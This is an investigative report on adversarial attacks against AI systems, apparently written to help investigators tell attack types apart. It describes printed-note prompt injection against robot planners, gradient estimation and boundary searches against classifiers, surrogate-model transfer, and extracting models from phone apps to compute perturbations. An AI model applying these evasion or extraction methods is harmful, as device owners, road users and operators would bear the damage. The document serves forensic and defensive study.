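A covered number plate is plain concealment, because it hides the number from people as well as from the camera. NIST uses "evasion" more broadly. Its real-world examples include people who wore masks or wigs to get past an online identity check, and phishing pages whose makers had cropped or blurred images to avoid detection. Some of these would have fooled a human checker too, so a report of an "evasion attack" may describe only a simple disguise. If a person looking at the stored picture can easily read what the model got wrong, adversarial misclassification remains possible.

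### Printed instructions

Some newer robots and vehicles use *vision-language models*, which interpret pictures and text together and can plan actions, so a readable sign can influence what the machine does. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three such models received photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets. The task was to put a fruit in the blue basket, but a printed note on the table suggested something else, such as using the red one. Across 5,670 trials, including those with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models are now old, and no robot carried out the plans.

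Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, computed both the wording and the appearance of their signs. They report success rates of up to 95.5% in object tracking from a drone, 81.8% in a driving task and 72.8% in simulated drone landings, and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. Plain signs often failed. One driving system ignored a "Proceed" sign and correctly stopped for pedestrians, but proceeded when the researchers changed the sign's colours.

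NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. Unlike in adversarial misclassification, the robot may identify the banana and every basket correctly and still choose the wrong basket, because it has treated the note as an order. The distinction has limits because text can also cause misclassification. Samarakoon and colleagues cite *typographic attacks*, in which text on an image overrides the model's classification of what the image shows. A written word might make a model call a banana a carrot, for example, though a person would still see a banana.

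An investigator can sometimes separate the two using the model's recorded reasoning. In the basket experiment, attacks rarely succeeded unless the model mentioned the note in its explanation, although it often mentioned the note and still acted correctly. Samarakoon and colleagues also repeated each task with a note reading "Have a nice day!" to check whether the error came from the instruction or from the presence of any text. The same control would work when investigating a real incident.

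Attacks also differ in how they reach the system. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes a printed notice in the robot's surroundings from an instruction that an attacker inserts into the task before it reaches the robot, for example by breaking into a task queue. Only the printed notice resembles adversarial misclassification in leaving the system untouched.

### Mistakes that nobody caused

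Models also make errors without any interference, and NIST leaves such errors out of its taxonomy. These errors can look like the result of an attack. When Agyemang and colleagues tested message filters on Apple devices, the filters labelled eight or nine out of ten specially written phishing messages as "transactional", the label for things like bank notices, before anyone had manipulated the text. The filters were built to catch advertising and were poor at recognising fraud.

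The researchers then inserted invisible characters between the letters of 20 ordinary test messages. The Indian-English filter had classified all 20 correctly before the change but got 13 wrong after it, so here the alteration caused the errors. A fraudster whose unaltered phishing message gets past a weak filter may well be guilty of fraud, but has not committed adversarial misclassification.

### An invented case: the parking gate

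Suppose the barrier at a car park opens for number plates on a list of permit holders. One evening it admits a car with the plate FKR 308. The camera logged the plate as FKR 303, which belongs to a permit holder whose car was at home. The operator still has the camera's picture.

There are at least four possible explanations. The driver may have put a printed pattern around the plate. Mud may have covered the left side of the 8. Someone may have swapped the model file in the gate's computer for one that lets this car in. Or someone may have poisoned the supplier's dataset with pictures of FKR 308 labelled as FKR 303. Four checks give a different combination of results for each explanation, assuming that nothing else is wrong:

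| Explanation | What a person reads in the picture | The same car with a clean, bare plate | Installed model file | The same picture on another gate with the official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | 308 | Read correctly | Matches the release | Misread |
| Mud | 303, or unclear | Read correctly | Matches the release | Misread |
| Swapped model file | 308 | Misread | Differs from the release | Read correctly |
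| Poisoned dataset | 308 | Misread | Matches the release | Misread |

If the error disappears when the investigator removes the printed pattern and returns when they put it back, with the car in the same position and light, the pattern is the cause. The log may also help by showing earlier failed attempts. Kalidasu and Ganapathy seldom got the false number they wanted from a number-plate reader, so a driver who used this method would probably have failed a few times first.

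Mud differs from the pattern because it misleads people too. If the driver smeared it on deliberately, it is concealment. If someone swapped the model file, only this gate is affected, and reinstalling the official model fixes it. Reinstalling doesn't help if the dataset was poisoned, because the official release contains the fault and every gate that uses it will misread the same plate.

Two other causes would produce the same results as rows in the table. A backdoor triggered by a sticker would look like the printed pattern, because the error comes and goes with the sticker and the model file matches the release. To tell them apart, the investigator would need to search the supplier's training data for pictures with the same sticker and the label FKR 303. An ordinary weakness in the model would look like the poisoned dataset, since some models may confuse 8 and 3 without any tampering.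 Wrongly labelled pictures of that plate would point to poisoning, especially if a model retrained without them reads the plate correctly, but the investigator would still have to show that somebody mislabelled them on purpose.

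## Telling white-box abuse from black-box abuse

Once an investigator knows that someone altered an input and left the model intact, they need to find out how that person knew what to alter. In *white-box abuse*, the offender computes the perturbation from the model's structure and parameters. In *black-box abuse*, the offender lacks the parameters and works from the system's outputs or from a substitute model. The distinction affects how reliable the attack is likely to be and what preparations to look for. It may also point to a second offence, copying a protected model.

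### What the offender knows and can do

Definitions of the classes differ slightly. *Addressing Emerging Threats* (Lee and Lee, 2024) classifies attacks by how many of the model's internal parameters the attacker has: all for white-box, some for *grey-box* and none for black-box. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Under NIST's definition, an offender who copied a complete model file from a phone but never saw the training data is a grey-box attacker. The difference matters little for adversarial misclassification, because computing a gradient requires the parameters and an input but not the training data. The table therefore treats possession of the parameters as the dividing line.

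| What the offender has | Class | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and parameters | White-box (grey-box for NIST if the training data is missing) | Computing the gradient exactly |
| Structure only, or parameters in a form that does not allow gradients | Grey-box | Building or finding a close substitute |
| Answers with scores | Black-box | Estimating the gradient |
| Bare answers | Black-box | Searching for the point where the answer changes |
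| No contact with the target model | Black-box | Preparing the attack on another model and hoping that it carries over |

Knowing how a model works does not give an attacker the opportunity to exploit it. For example, someone who has every parameter of a door lock's model must still stand in front of the lock to attack it.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Some systems return a *score* with each answer, such as "stop sign, 94%". An attacker who sees the score can measure the gradient instead of computing it. The simplest way is to change one input value slightly, submit the image again and note how far the model's error moves:

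*gᵢ* ≈ [*J*(*x* + *h* · *eᵢ*) − *J*(*x*)] / *h*

The attacker uses the score to work out *J*(*x*), the model's error on the image *x*. The term *eᵢ* means that the small step *h* changes only the *i*th input value, and *gᵢ* is the estimated gradient for that value.

The linear classifier in the earlier example had 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.3 or −0.3, and gave an image a score of 2.0. The attacker raises the first input by 0.01. If the score rises to 2.003, the weight is 0.3, and if it falls to 1.997, the weight is −0.3. Repeating this for every input takes 1,001 queries, including one for the original image. The attacker then knows every weight and can alter the image exactly as someone with the model file would.

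A small photograph has about 150,000 inputs, so estimating the gradient once takes about 150,000 queries, or more than four hours at ten queries a second. A neural network's gradient also changes as the image changes, so a ten-step attack would take about 1.5 million queries. An attacker who has the model's parameters can instead compute the gradient at each step with one run of backpropagation.

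Practical methods use fewer queries by accepting a rougher estimate. One method changes whole blocks of pixels together. Dividing the image into a 16 by 16 grid of blocks, with three colour values each, leaves 768 values to test. Another, natural evolution strategies, makes random changes to the whole image and combines them according to their effect on the score. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

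That number is small for a program that submits image files to an online service, but large for someone who has to print a sign and hold it up to a camera each time. Two photographs of the same sign also differ slightly, and this variation can hide the effect the attacker is trying to measure. Rounding can hide it too, since a system that reported scores to two decimal places would show no change in the example above. The attacker could take larger steps, but the estimate would then be less accurate.

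### Searching with bare answers

Many products reveal only the result, for example by opening a door or keeping it shut. The attacker can then start from an image that already produces the desired wrong result and gradually change it to resemble the original image while keeping that result.

Suppose the attacker has a picture of a stop sign and wants the model to label it a speed limit sign. They blend it half and half with a picture of a speed limit sign and submit the result. If the model answers "speed limit", the next blend contains more of the stop sign. If it answers "stop sign", the next blend contains less. Each query halves the range in which the answer could change, so ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

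At that point the blend may still look like a double exposure. The Boundary Attack, the first method of this kind, improves it with small random steps, keeping each step only if the answer stays wrong and the blend gets closer to the stop sign image. HopSkipJumpAttack, a later version, estimates the best direction from groups of answers, so it needs fewer queries.

An answer without a score carries much less information, so this search generally needs more queries. Its results also lie very close to the point where the answer changes, which may make them fragile. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) reports tests on phone apps in which perturbations from the Boundary Attack carried over to a related model in 8% of trials, compared with 39% for the best iterative gradient method. The comparison is only rough because the methods had different perturbation limits.

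### Borrowing a surrogate model

The third black-box method is to prepare the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose parameters the attacker can fully access, and then use it on the target. NIST describes two ways to get a surrogate. Attackers can query the target and train a substitute on its outputs. They can also prepare the perturbation on several existing models at once, without querying the target, hoping that a perturbation that fools them all will also fool the target.

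Researchers have used substitute models against real products. NIST mentions a team that evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a "shadow" model and applying what they learned from it. In their survey of AI on mobile devices, Huang and colleagues describe how Cao and others recorded the inputs and outputs of Android apps, trained substitutes on them and used these substitutes to fool the original models.

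An attacker who takes this route may send the target few or no queries, but also gets no feedback before the real attempt. Success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, as Huang, Hu and Chen's study showed. They collected 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, a Google format for phones. Of these, 182 were identical copies of standard Google models. Among the other 85 models, 43 were more than 80% similar in structure to a model in TensorFlow Hub, a public library. Developers often *fine-tune* such a public model, meaning they retrain part of it for their own task, which saves data and computing time.

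Huang, Hu and Chen picked ten fine-tuned models from apps and found ten ordinary images for each. They used 11 methods to compute perturbations on the public model that each app's model was fine-tuned from and, for comparison, on randomly chosen public models. Perturbations computed on the matching public model succeeded in 23% of trials. Those computed on randomly chosen models succeeded in 7% and never worked on six of the ten app models.

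Attacks succeeded more often against models that were more similar to their public originals. A skin cancer model that shared over 98% of its parameters with its original erred in 57% of trials, while a fruit model that shared about 30% erred in 4%. The study used only 100 images, and its statement that all ten apps were attacked successfully means only that each model made some errors. Still, the results show that an offender who knows where a model came from has a considerable advantage over one who guesses.

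### Taking the model out of the product

An end device may contain the model that a black-box attacker has to approximate. To extract it from an Android app, researchers unpack the app with Apktool, a free program, and look for files with endings typical of models, such as ".tflite". They then load each file and run it on random data to check that it is complete.

Attackers can often extract models from apps. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on reconstructing compiled models, Sun and others found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted. If both figures refer to shares of apps, about 80% of the apps were open to extraction. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, gives a lower success rate for extraction from app packages, at 48.81% of all models, or 33.83% when identical models count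 only once. The figures come from different samples, and none of them covers cars or door locks.

According to the same review, an attacker can also read the model from the device's memory while it runs, infer details about it from side signals, or reconstruct it from its answers. Reconstruction produces a surrogate rather than a true copy.

### Why the file alone did not give a gradient

Until a few years ago, a model file from a phone did not give an attacker full white-box access. Training software can run a model forwards to get an answer and backwards to get a gradient, but TensorFlow Lite was built to run models forwards only. Developers also convert their models to make them smaller and faster, for example by storing parameters as 8-bit whole numbers instead of decimals and by using operations made for phone processors. Ordinary training software cannot compute gradients through many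 of the operations in a converted model.

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, therefore called an attacker with such a file a grey-box attacker. Google's official tool for converting the files back had been obsolete since TensorFlow 1.9. To build a better surrogate, they used the extracted parameters to work out which public model the developer had started from and which layers were unchanged. They then trained a small model from the same public model, only to separate one chosen class from everything else, and computed the perturbation on that. The attack worked against 38 of 53 apps with fine-tuned models, including apps for traffic signs and skin cancer. This result counts apps rather than images, so it is not comparable with the 23% from the year before.

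iPhone apps seemed safer still, because Core ML, Apple's format, revealed a model's structure but not its parameters. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, got around this by looking for the same model in the Android version of the app. They examined 2,907 iPhone apps and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. For ten Core ML models with an Android twin, they rebuilt the twin layer by layer in training software and computed perturbations on it. These fooled the Android models in 72% of trials and the iPhone models in 70%. (The paper's introduction gives 75% for the iPhone models, but its results table supports the lower number.)

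They also fed altered pictures into the real apps. One app labelled an Australian magpie as a satin bowerbird, and another labelled a man as a woman. The method works only if a model has a twin, and about 18% of the iPhone models did. Agyemang and colleagues have since edited some parameters of Apple models on a virtual iPhone, showing that these parameters have become less of an obstacle.

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues removed most of the remaining difficulty of converting extracted models for white-box attacks. They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models. Existing software could convert only 16 of them (6.6%) into a form that allows gradients to be computed. Their own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%).

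REOM first translates the model into ONNX, a common exchange format, and then repairs what blocks the gradient:

- It turns stored whole numbers back into decimals by subtracting an offset and multiplying by a scale, both of which are in the file. A stored value of 200 with an offset of 128 and a scale of 0.01 becomes 0.72.
- It replaces special phone operations with combinations of basic ones that do the same thing.
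- For an operation it does not know, it looks for one with a similar name and tests on 100 random inputs whether the two give nearly the same results.

All 18 failures involved operations for which REOM found no equivalent. On nine models tested with labelled pictures, the converted version's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked those nine models using many small gradient steps. The table gives the share of correctly recognised images that the models misclassified after the attack, with any wrong answer counted as a success. The first two columns of results are for perturbations computed on the converted model, and the last is for perturbations computed on a fine-tuned public surrogate.

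| What the model recognises | Converted model, size 0.01 | Converted model, size 1.0 | Surrogate, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 89.0% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Cassava disease | 58.0% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Other plant diseases | 0.8% | 100% | 2.0% |
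| Sign language | 0.6% | 100% | 12.4% |

The paper's headline result is that the attack success rate rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with perturbations a hundred times smaller. Both numbers come from the first row of the table. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* wrongly repeats them as a general comparison of white-box and black-box methods. With the smallest perturbations, four of the nine models rarely made mistakes.

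The two columns for size 1.0 give a fairer comparison, and there the parameters made a large difference for every model. They mattered even more when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. These attacks succeeded 72% to 99.9% of the time with the converted model and at most 11% of the time with the surrogate. However, the researchers gave image files directly to the models. An offender who puts a printed pattern in front of a camera still faces the losses from printing, distance and light.

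### From the offender's copy to someone else's device

Because manufacturers ship the same model to everybody, an offender can extract it from a purchased device and compute a perturbation to use against somebody else's. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *cross-node attack*. The offender has white-box access to one device and no access to the other, but if both run the same model, what the offender learns about it from the first applies equally to the second. In one of the paper's tests, a single-step gradient attack computed on one copy of a model always worked on an identical copy.

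Huang and colleagues consider extraction from a running system practical when attackers use their own prepared device, and harder when they target someone else's. An investigator who finds no trace of intrusion on the victim's device therefore cannot rule out white-box abuse, because the traces may be on another device of the same type.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose giving every device slightly different parameters. They treat each row of parameters in a layer as a vector and add random noise to the largest components of its direction, leaving its length unchanged. They aim to keep the answers for ordinary images the same while moving the points at which answers change to different places on each device. The manufacturer does this once for each copy of the model, without retraining.

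This defence stopped an average of 68.7% of attacks prepared on another copy of the model, compared with 22.3% for the best existing defence, and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. It worked much less well when the attacker had the manufacturer's original model, stopping only 46% of attacks even with the strongest noise. Attackers might also reconstruct the original by collecting many differing copies.

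These tests used standard research models and image collections, and counted an attack as successful only if it produced the specific wrong answer the attacker had chosen. An offender who would accept any error would probably succeed more often. If manufacturers adopted the method, they would have to record the hash of every copy, because a device's model file would no longer match a single official release.

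### What protection changes

Encryption keeps an attacker from copying a usable model file out of an app. But the app has to decrypt the model before using it, which leaves the parameters in the device's memory. Huang and colleagues describe tools that watch a running app, find the decrypted model in memory and copy it. One such tool, DeMistify, also reuses the app's own code to run the extracted models. *NeuroDeX* reports that DeMistify got 82.73% of them to run.

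Developers can also disguise the model by renaming its parts, adding useless layers or hiding the parameters in program code. ModelObfuscator, a tool that does this, later proved vulnerable too. Developers can instead compile the model into a standalone program, which merges neighbouring layers and leaves no standard model file. REOM cannot handle such programs, but *NeuroDeX* and an earlier tool, REDLC, aim to reconstruct models from them. Compilation therefore also delays attackers more than it stops them.

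Secure hardware offers stronger protection. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated area of a processor that is meant to keep its contents from the rest of the device's software. The device can run the whole model there or only selected parts. Partial protection can fail. ArrowMatch, a recent attack on language models, targets systems that keep part of the model in the secure area and the remaining parameters outside in scrambled form. It compares the scrambled parameters with those of public models, finds the closest matches by direction and so recovers the private parameters. Like Huang, Hu and Chen's 2021 attack on phone apps, it exploits the fact that developers start from public models and change them only a little.

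This is likely to matter more as language and vision-language models move onto phones. Huang and colleagues point to Google's Gemma 4 family, which has two versions made for mobile devices. Anyone can download such a model's parameters. If a manufacturer uses the model unchanged, the offender has white-box access without extracting anything. If the manufacturer has fine-tuned it, the public version is an obvious surrogate.

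A hidden model can still leak some information. In one experiment described in the same survey, researchers measured a phone's power consumption while it ran a model and inferred the model's structure. Knowing the structure helps an attacker choose a surrogate, though it does not reveal the parameters.

Running the model on a server keeps the model file out of the offender's hands. The provider can also withhold scores, limit the number of attempts and look for suspicious series of queries. If a door lock allowed five attempts an hour, a search with 1,000 queries would take more than eight days. But a server-based product loses the speed and independence of distributed inference, and its users have to send their pictures or recordings to the provider.

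All of these measures make the offender's work harder by moving them from white-box to black-box methods, but none changes how the model classifies an altered input. NIST notes that neural networks remain vulnerable to attackers who see only scores or labels, and that researchers have defeated several defences that worked by concealing the gradient. The surrogate column in the table above shows that attacks without the target's gradient still succeeded on between 2% and 41% of images. The researchers used the extracted file to choose a similar public model for those attacks, so an attacker without the file would probably do worse. Protecting the model is therefore worthwhile for a manufacturer, but it does not replace making the model more robust.

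### Signs of each kind of access

White-box and black-box abuse require different preparation, so material found with a suspect may show which method they used. None of the signs below is conclusive, because developers, researchers and hobbyists do many of the same things.

| What the investigator finds | Access it suggests | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The product's model file, together with a version converted for training software | White-box | Security testing or research |
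| A second product of the same type with its protections disabled | White-box, or an attempt at it | Repair, or practice with black-box methods |
| Many nearly identical inputs with a recorded score for each | Black-box, estimating the gradient | Routine testing of the product |
| Blends of two images that close in on the point where the answer changes | Black-box, working from bare answers | Research on the model's reliability |
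| A large set of inputs and answers, and a model trained on them | Black-box, with a surrogate built from queries | A competitor copying the product |
| A public model and perturbation software, but no queries or extracted file | Black-box, by transfer | Study or research unrelated to the case |
| A faint pattern that produced one chosen answer at the first recorded attempt | White-box, possibly through an identical copy | Earlier attempts on another device, or luck |

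Records of queries may exist on the device, with the provider or on the suspect's computer. A lack of records does not rule out black-box abuse, because a transfer attack may not require querying the target system.

The strength of a perturbation is a weaker clue than how the offender prepared it. White-box methods usually achieve more with smaller changes, but a good surrogate can come close, as the nearly equal results for Android and iPhone models showed. A large, conspicuous pattern is not evidence of black-box abuse, because offenders with full access also need strong patterns if the attack has to work through a camera.

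### Cases that fit neither class

An update can turn a white-box attack into a black-box one. Hu and colleagues found version 17 of a bird recognition model in an Android app and version 18 in the iPhone app. Someone who extracts version 17 has white-box access to that version, but is using it as a surrogate if they attack version 18. The same happens when a manufacturer updates a lock or car between the extraction and the offence. Investigators therefore need the version that the device was running at the time of the offence, because testing the current version may give the wrong result.

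The label "white-box" or "black-box" may also describe someone other than the person who committed the act. A technically skilled person could extract a model, compute a pattern and pass it on as a file for printing. The person who sticks the printed pattern on a sign does not need the model's parameters, query access or a surrogate model, and may not know how the pattern works. In that case, "white-box" correctly describes how the pattern was made, but it is not evidence of what the person who used it knew.

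Some offenders cause misclassification without calculating how to change the input. The makers of the phishing pages that NIST mentions only cropped, masked or blurred images. These cases are closer to black-box abuse because the offenders lacked the model's parameters, but there was no sign that they had estimated a gradient or used a surrogate model. A search of their computers might well find no machine learning software.

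## Criminal scenarios in the literature and recorded cases

Most writers on AI crime focus on criminals who use AI and give much less space to criminals who deceive it. For their 2019 review, *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues searched five databases in October 2017 for research on AI in each area of English criminal law, and found little material. They found no significant results for motor vehicle offences or criminal damage, which might cover altering a road sign. The closest scenarios they discuss are malware made to deceive a detector and cloned voices used to open locks. A 2022 review by Blauth and colleagues, also called *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, lists "integrity attacks" as one of four types of AI abuse.

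Criminal scenarios also appear in two reports written for policymakers and police. Marcus Comiter wrote *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for Harvard's Belfer Center, and *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) comes from the security company Trend Micro, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the EU police agency Europol. The second report separates present abuses, for which there are documented cases or research, from future ones. It lists misleading cars and deceiving face recognition as future abuses. Researchers had already produced both kinds of error, but their criminal use was still hypothetical.

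The table lists the principal scenarios. "Experiment" in the last column means that somebody has made a system give the wrong answer, not that anybody has committed the crime. The main source for medical images is *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* by Finlayson and colleagues (2018).

| What the offender gains | Device or system | Wrong answer sought | Victim | Described by | Basis |
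|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or disruption | Self-driving car | Stop sign read as a green light | Road users | Belfer Center | Experiments on signs; the crime is conjecture |
| Entry under another name | Airport kiosk or door camera | Stranger taken for an authorised person | The person impersonated, the operator | Belfer Center | Experiments with spectacle frames |
| Anonymity | Surveillance camera | No face found, or the wrong one | Possibly nobody | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Demonstration with make-up |
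| Escape from a fine or search | Number-plate reader | Wrong number or none | The authority, or another motorist | Kalidasu and Ganapathy | Experiment |
| A disabled alarm | Security camera | Cat taken for an intruder | The building's owner | Belfer Center | Conjecture |
| Control of a home | Voice assistant | Harmless sound taken for a command | The household | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Experiments on sound; the burglary is conjecture |
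| Infection of a device | Antivirus software | Malware taken for a harmless file | The device's owner | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Experiment |
| Payment of a false claim | Insurer's image classifier | Healthy tissue taken for diseased | The insurer or patient | Finlayson and colleagues | Experiment on classifiers; the fraud is conjecture |

### Misled vehicles

Comiter begins with a scenario in which a terrorist goes on foot to put tape on stop signs, at a total cost of about $1.50. A few pieces of tape make a self-driving car misread a stop sign as a green light. At a quiet junction this causes an accident, and at the largest junctions of major cities it brings the transport system to a halt.

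The first part of this scenario has some experimental support, although Eykholt and colleagues made classifiers misread a sign as a speed limit sign, not as a green light, and they had built those classifiers themselves. The second part is conjecture. It assumes that a large share of the cars at those junctions run susceptible models and that neither a driver nor another part of the car intervenes.

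Comiter also cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its AI failed to detect her, and argues that an attack would have produced exactly the same failure. The accident, which involved no attack, shows how much harm a detection failure can cause, but not that an offender could cause one deliberately.

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol describe a test in which black tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign led a system to read 85 mph in 58% of trials. They also describe two ways to trap a self-driving car:

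- The artist James Bridle drew two circles in salt, a broken line outside and a solid line inside. A car that follows traffic rules may cross the broken line to enter, but must not cross the solid one to leave.
- An offender could set up a ring of "detour left" signs a kilometre wide, so that cars keep turning until a human driver disobeys a sign.

These traps fit the category less well than the tape does, because the car may classify the solid line and the detour signs correctly. The offender would then have supplied false information without causing a misclassification. A human driver could also believe an official-looking detour sign.

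Criminals could strand cars to block a road during a bank robbery or to delay firefighters. According to the report, this would take fewer than one in 100 vehicles, but the report includes no experiment to support that figure. In a similar scenario for delivery drones, described in the report as speculative, thieves would use false radio signals and a large "H" in a circle on the ground to make a lost drone land where they are waiting.

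An extortionist would need less technical success than someone trying to cause injury. They could film one car misreading one sign altered with stickers, then demand money from a manufacturer or a city by threatening to alter more signs. The threat might work even if the stickers usually failed, because the recipient could not easily find out how often they fooled cars. No experiment or recorded case supports this scenario, and an investigator who receives such a demand should first test whether the film is genuine.

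### Deceived face recognition

An offender may want a camera to identify them as someone else or not to identify them at all. Comiter raises both possibilities for automated border kiosks and for police systems that compare faces with a database of mugshots. The experimental evidence comes from Sharif and colleagues, whose spectacle frames were much better at hiding the wearer's identity than at imitating a chosen person.

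Impersonation is the more obviously criminal of the two, since it can open a door, a phone or an account. Criminals also have more alternatives to it. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol mention anecdotal reports of criminals who manipulated live video to insert false identity documents during online bank checks. That attack replaces the camera's picture, so it falls outside the subject of this report. Another alternative is a face *morph*, which blends two people's faces in one passport photograph so that both can use it. A good morph deceives border guards as well as software, so it is closer to forgery than to adversarial misclassification.

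Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol describe make-up that acts as a disposable "virtual face" to keep the wearer anonymous. Their example is the black and white clown make-up worn by Juggalos, fans of the hip-hop duo Insane Clown Posse. In a demonstration on a few photographs, software misplaced the jawline, eyes or eyebrows of painted faces, but no success rate was measured. The three organisations add that systems that measure depth, such as Apple's Face ID, can resist such make-up, though less well at a distance and with a single camera.

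Make-up could appeal to offenders because it is cheap, easy to remove and legal to own. The same qualities make it useful to protesters, who had been sharing advice on using it since at least 2010. Comiter accepts that deceiving an AI system can protect people from an oppressive government, and compares it with software that hides a person's internet use. Investigators therefore need evidence of a separate offence before treating make-up as part of a crime.

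### Plate readers and alarms

A driver who makes a plate reader return no number may avoid a toll, a fine or a police search. A false number can also harm the registered owner of that number, who may be billed or sought by the police. The rim that Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested could in principle cause either error, though it seldom produced a number chosen in advance.

Comiter proposes defeating a camera in another way, by making it raise so many false alarms that the owner switches it off. For example, a video system might be made to repeatedly classify a stray cat or a moving tree as an intruder. Once the system is off, a burglar could enter without a disguise.

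In this scenario, the altered inputs come before the burglary, possibly by several weeks, and investigators may have no recording from the night itself. However, Comiter reports no experiment, and an offender might achieve the same result by releasing a real cat.

Microphones can also serve as surveillance devices. The US National Institute of Justice has funded research on identifying a gun's type and calibre from the sound of a shot. Comiter speculates that "smart silencers" could alter the sound so that the software attributes the shot to another gun. Comiter also speculates that the technique behind the 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier took for a rifle, could be applied to a 3D-printed gun to make it pass as something harmless.

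### Covert commands to voice assistants

In the voice scenario from Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, an offender uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find a smart speaker exposed to the internet. The offender exploits a weakness in the speaker to make it play a sound file. A voice assistant in the same room picks up the sound. If the assistant controls the home's lights, heating or locks, the offender can control them too.

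In the simplest version, the file contains ordinary speech. The assistant recognises the words correctly but carries out a command from the wrong person because it fails to check who gave the command. Only the stealth version, in which people hear nothing or something harmless, resembles adversarial misclassification. Breaking into the speaker is still a separate and more familiar offence. An offender could avoid the break-in by broadcasting the sound or placing it in a video, but would have less control over which assistants picked it up.

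*Artificial Intelligence Crime*, by King and colleagues, cites a related prediction that criminals could use a victim's cloned voice to open doors, safes and vehicles or to deal with a bank. Adobe's software at the time needed a 20-minute recording to learn a voice. By 2020, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had found a forum advertisement for a tool that needed a five-second recording.

A cloned voice deceives a human listener and a voice lock in the same way, so it is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. An offender who can imitate the owner's voice with a ready-made program has little reason to compute a noise that only the lock accepts as the owner's voice.

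### Malicious files and messages

Files are in several ways a better target than signs or faces. The offender controls every byte, no camera or printer degrades the alteration, and the same file can go to thousands of people. The device's filter must classify the file as harmless, and the file must still do its damage when it runs. The usual requirement that a person notice nothing does not apply, because few people read the contents of a program.

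Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol list several experiments, including AVPASS, a tool that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2017. AVPASS works out which features and rules an antivirus engine relies on, then disguises Android malware as a harmless app. The researchers tested more than 5,000 malware samples on VirusTotal, and none was detected. Some of the rules AVPASS evades are handwritten, so it was not only evading trained models.

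Another system attacks machine-learning detectors using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. The program changes a malicious Windows file without breaking it, submits the file to the detector and receives a reward if it passes. Over many attempts it learns which changes help. This is a black-box method, like the searches described earlier that use only the detector's verdict, and it suits files because each attempt takes almost no effort.

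Attackers can deceive message filters in the same way. In a 2015 demonstration, a program generated large numbers of readable emails, tried them on spam filters and kept the wording that got through. *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example, in which the sender alters letters in a malicious email so that the filter accepts it.

Comiter is most concerned about filters that look for terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. An offender can change such an image so slightly that it looks the same to viewers but no longer triggers the filter. Someone who knows nothing about the model can upload random variations until one stays online, and then reuse whatever worked. Comiter reports no test on a working filter. Many of these filters run on a platform's servers rather than in an end device.

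### Medical images and insurance claims

Finlayson and colleagues tested classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. They caused wrong diagnoses by altering images with faint perturbations and with visible patches. The classifiers were research models that received image files directly.

The criminal scenario is insurance fraud. If an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only when its software classifies a photograph as cancerous, a dishonest doctor could add a perturbation to the photograph of a harmless mole so that the software approves the operation. The insurer would lose money, and the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. A human reviewer who later opens the file would see an ordinary harmless mole, which could expose the fraud.

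Unlike a stranger in front of a car, the doctor has a legitimate role in supplying the input and can alter the file before sending it, so printing and photographing do not degrade the alteration. However, the doctor could easily use older forms of fraud instead, such as submitting another patient's picture or billing for treatment that never took place. The device is usually the insurer's server, though a phone app that assesses skin lesions would bring the same problem into an end device.

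### How experts rated these threats

In February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London held a two-day workshop to compare possible AI crimes. The 31 participants were 14 academics, seven people from private companies and 10 from the public sector, including police and defence staff. They looked up to 15 years ahead and could include conduct that was not yet illegal.

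Working in six groups, they rated each crime on four separate scales:

- *Harm* to victims or society.
- *Criminal profit*, which meant achieving whatever the offender wanted, including terror or damage to a reputation.
- *Achievability*, given the technology, data and engineering required.
- *Defeatability*, where a high rating meant that the crime would be difficult to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

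For each scale, a group placed notes describing the crimes on a grid of 16 squares. The grid had seven columns, with one square in each end column and four in the middle one, so only a few crimes could receive extreme ratings. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged similar crimes and averaged the groups' results. They then standardised each scale to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, giving comparable ratings for 18 crimes.

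The combined score was the smaller of two sums:

min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

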